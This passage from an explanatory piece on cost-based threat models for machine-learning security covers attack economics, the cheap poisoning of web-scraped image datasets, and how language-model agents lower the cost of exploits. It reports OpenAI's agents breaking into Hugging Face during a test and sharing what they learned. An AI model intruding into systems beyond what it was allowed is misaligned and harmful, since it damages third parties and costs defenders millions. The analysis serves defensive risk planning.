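Attackers might switch or give up in response to the defence, but the calculation uses a fixed rate of attacks. If the robust model makes the attack unprofitable and all ten attackers stop, it saves the full $50,000 and is worth its cost. If the company keeps the weak model and other attackers hear about it, the number of attacks may rise from ten to 50. The game of Dalvi and colleagues handles this better, because the attacker reconsiders whenever the defence changes. A designer can combine the approaches by first working out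 which attacks would still be profitable under each defence, and then estimating how many to expect.

### What attacks have cost

Apruzzese and colleagues found three papers that priced their attacks in real currency. One used light from projectors, some of which sell for a few hundred dollars, to fool an object detector. The other two calculated that the queries for their attacks on commercial services would cost a few dollars. Sheatsley and co-workers added computing time to the usual distance limits in the threat models for their study of recombined attacks. All these measures cover running an existing attack and leave out the researchers' own months of work.

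Poisoning can be cheap as well. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and co-workers studied image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses belonged to expired domains, which anyone could buy and fill with new pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. This estimate applies to the collections as they were then, and covers placing the pictures but not designing poison that works.

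Carlini and co-workers returned to attack economics in 2025, this time to ask how language models would affect ordinary software exploits. lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, a 2026 blog post, gives their simplified formula:

value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Suppose an application has 2,000 users and a criminal can make $5 from each by exploiting it. The exploit brings in $10,000, so it isn't worth building for $30,000, but if it costs only $2,000 to build, the criminal makes a profit of $8,000. Lower costs therefore put at risk small products that attackers used to ignore.

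The blog post also cites reported figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public at the time. About 1,000 runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. A working exploit for a known Linux flaw cost less than $2,000 and took about a day. These are second-hand figures for a developer's own product, and they concern ordinary software, so they don't show what it would cost to have an AI agent fool a commercial spam filter.

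Defenders' costs can be far higher. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI used three million hours of processor time to investigate. Experts estimated that this time was worth $4 million to $15 million, according to *Fortune*, as cited by lucavauda. Counting only stolen money or data would leave out this cost.

### Cheaper labour and yesterday's attackers

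If phishers blur and crop logos because skilled labour is expensive, cheaper labour could change their choice. In the spam example, suppose an AI agent lowers the cost of the crafted attack from $2,000 to $200. The crafted attack now breaks even at about 2,200 messages, while the crude one still needs 10,000. Whenever the crafted attack costs less than $900, as it does here, it makes more money than the crude attack at any volume where the crude attack is profitable.

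This weakens the argument that systems will be safe because attackers have avoided expensive attacks in the past, but it doesn't show that attackers have changed their methods. Defenders can use AI agents too. If the agents help analysts block the crafted messages after the first 2,000, the attack loses money even if it costs only $200. Crude attacks may also improve, since an agent can try many combinations of blurring and cropping without computing a gradient.

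A criminal who can use software exploits to break into a company for $2,000 has less reason to fool its model, which supports Raff and colleagues' argument that attackers have easier options. But the same break-in might let him copy the model's weights. Raff and colleagues called white-box attacks "impractical" in their grid because the necessary information was expensive, which becomes less true as the price of stealing it falls.

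Low costs also let attackers fail more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q at 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of success and, at $20 each, cost $20,000. lucavauda points out that attempts by AI agents aren't independent, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on what they had learned, so their chances could rise faster than the formula predicts. But repetition doesn't help against a barrier that the attacker has no chance of passing, such as a payment system that refuses all transfers without a physical key.

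In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Raff and colleagues had expected that attacks on models would eventually become the easiest way to break in as companies improved their ordinary security. They therefore wanted companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and recommended that governments, banks, and firms whose models other companies build into their products address it sooner.

### Unknown costs

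The most obvious objection to cost-based threat models is that nobody knows the numbers. Attackers don't disclose their costs and earnings, and a company may not notice every attack. Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of predictions to estimate an upper limit for p. If reviewers check 3,000 predictions and find no attacks, p is probably below 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. But this limit covers only attacks that the reviewers can recognise, and 0.1% of a million decisions is still 1,000 attacks, a hundred times as many as in the payment example.

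A designer who can't estimate a cost can still calculate the value at which the decision would change. The payment company needs to know whether there could be more than 13 attacks, but not whether to expect nine or eleven, because the robust model loses money in both cases. This calculation shows which unknown is worth investigating, but the company has to repeat it when prices change. lucavauda argues that past attack rates have become a poor guide because AI capabilities are changing fast, and would use risk estimates to set priorities rather than to predict next year's losses.

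Average annual loss can also hide the risk of a ruinous attack. Ten attacks a year at $5,000 each cost $50,000 a year, and one $5 million attack every hundred years costs the same on average. A company with $1 million in reserves can survive the small attacks but not the large one. Citing research on data breaches, lucavauda notes that a few very large losses dominate the average, and recommends also looking at the worst few per cent of outcomes.

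### Harm to others and attackers who don't want money

A company that adds up its own costs has no reason to include harm to anyone else. Suppose each successful attack on the payment company also costs its customers $3,000 that it doesn't repay. The robust model would then prevent $48,000 of total losses, more than the $40,000 it costs, but the company would still lose money by adopting it. The model's added errors may also harm customers, for instance by blocking legitimate payments. A threat model should specify whose losses it counts. If it includes customers' losses, the company's own accounts aren't enough to determine whether the defence is worthwhile, and liability rules or contracts may have to give the company a reason to build it.

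State-backed attackers may accept large financial losses to obtain secrets or cause disruption. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that counting working hours makes little sense if an attacker has unlimited resources, but they want authors to state that assumption. They add that even states have limited resources, so researchers shouldn't assume otherwise by default. Dalvi and colleagues' utility U_A can represent the value of a stolen secret as well as a sale, though the designer must guess what the secret is worth to a foreign government.

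The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not after money either. According to lucavauda, they demanded no ransom and had no buyer for what they found. A designer who had ruled out the attack as unprofitable would have misjudged both the motive and the kind of attacker.
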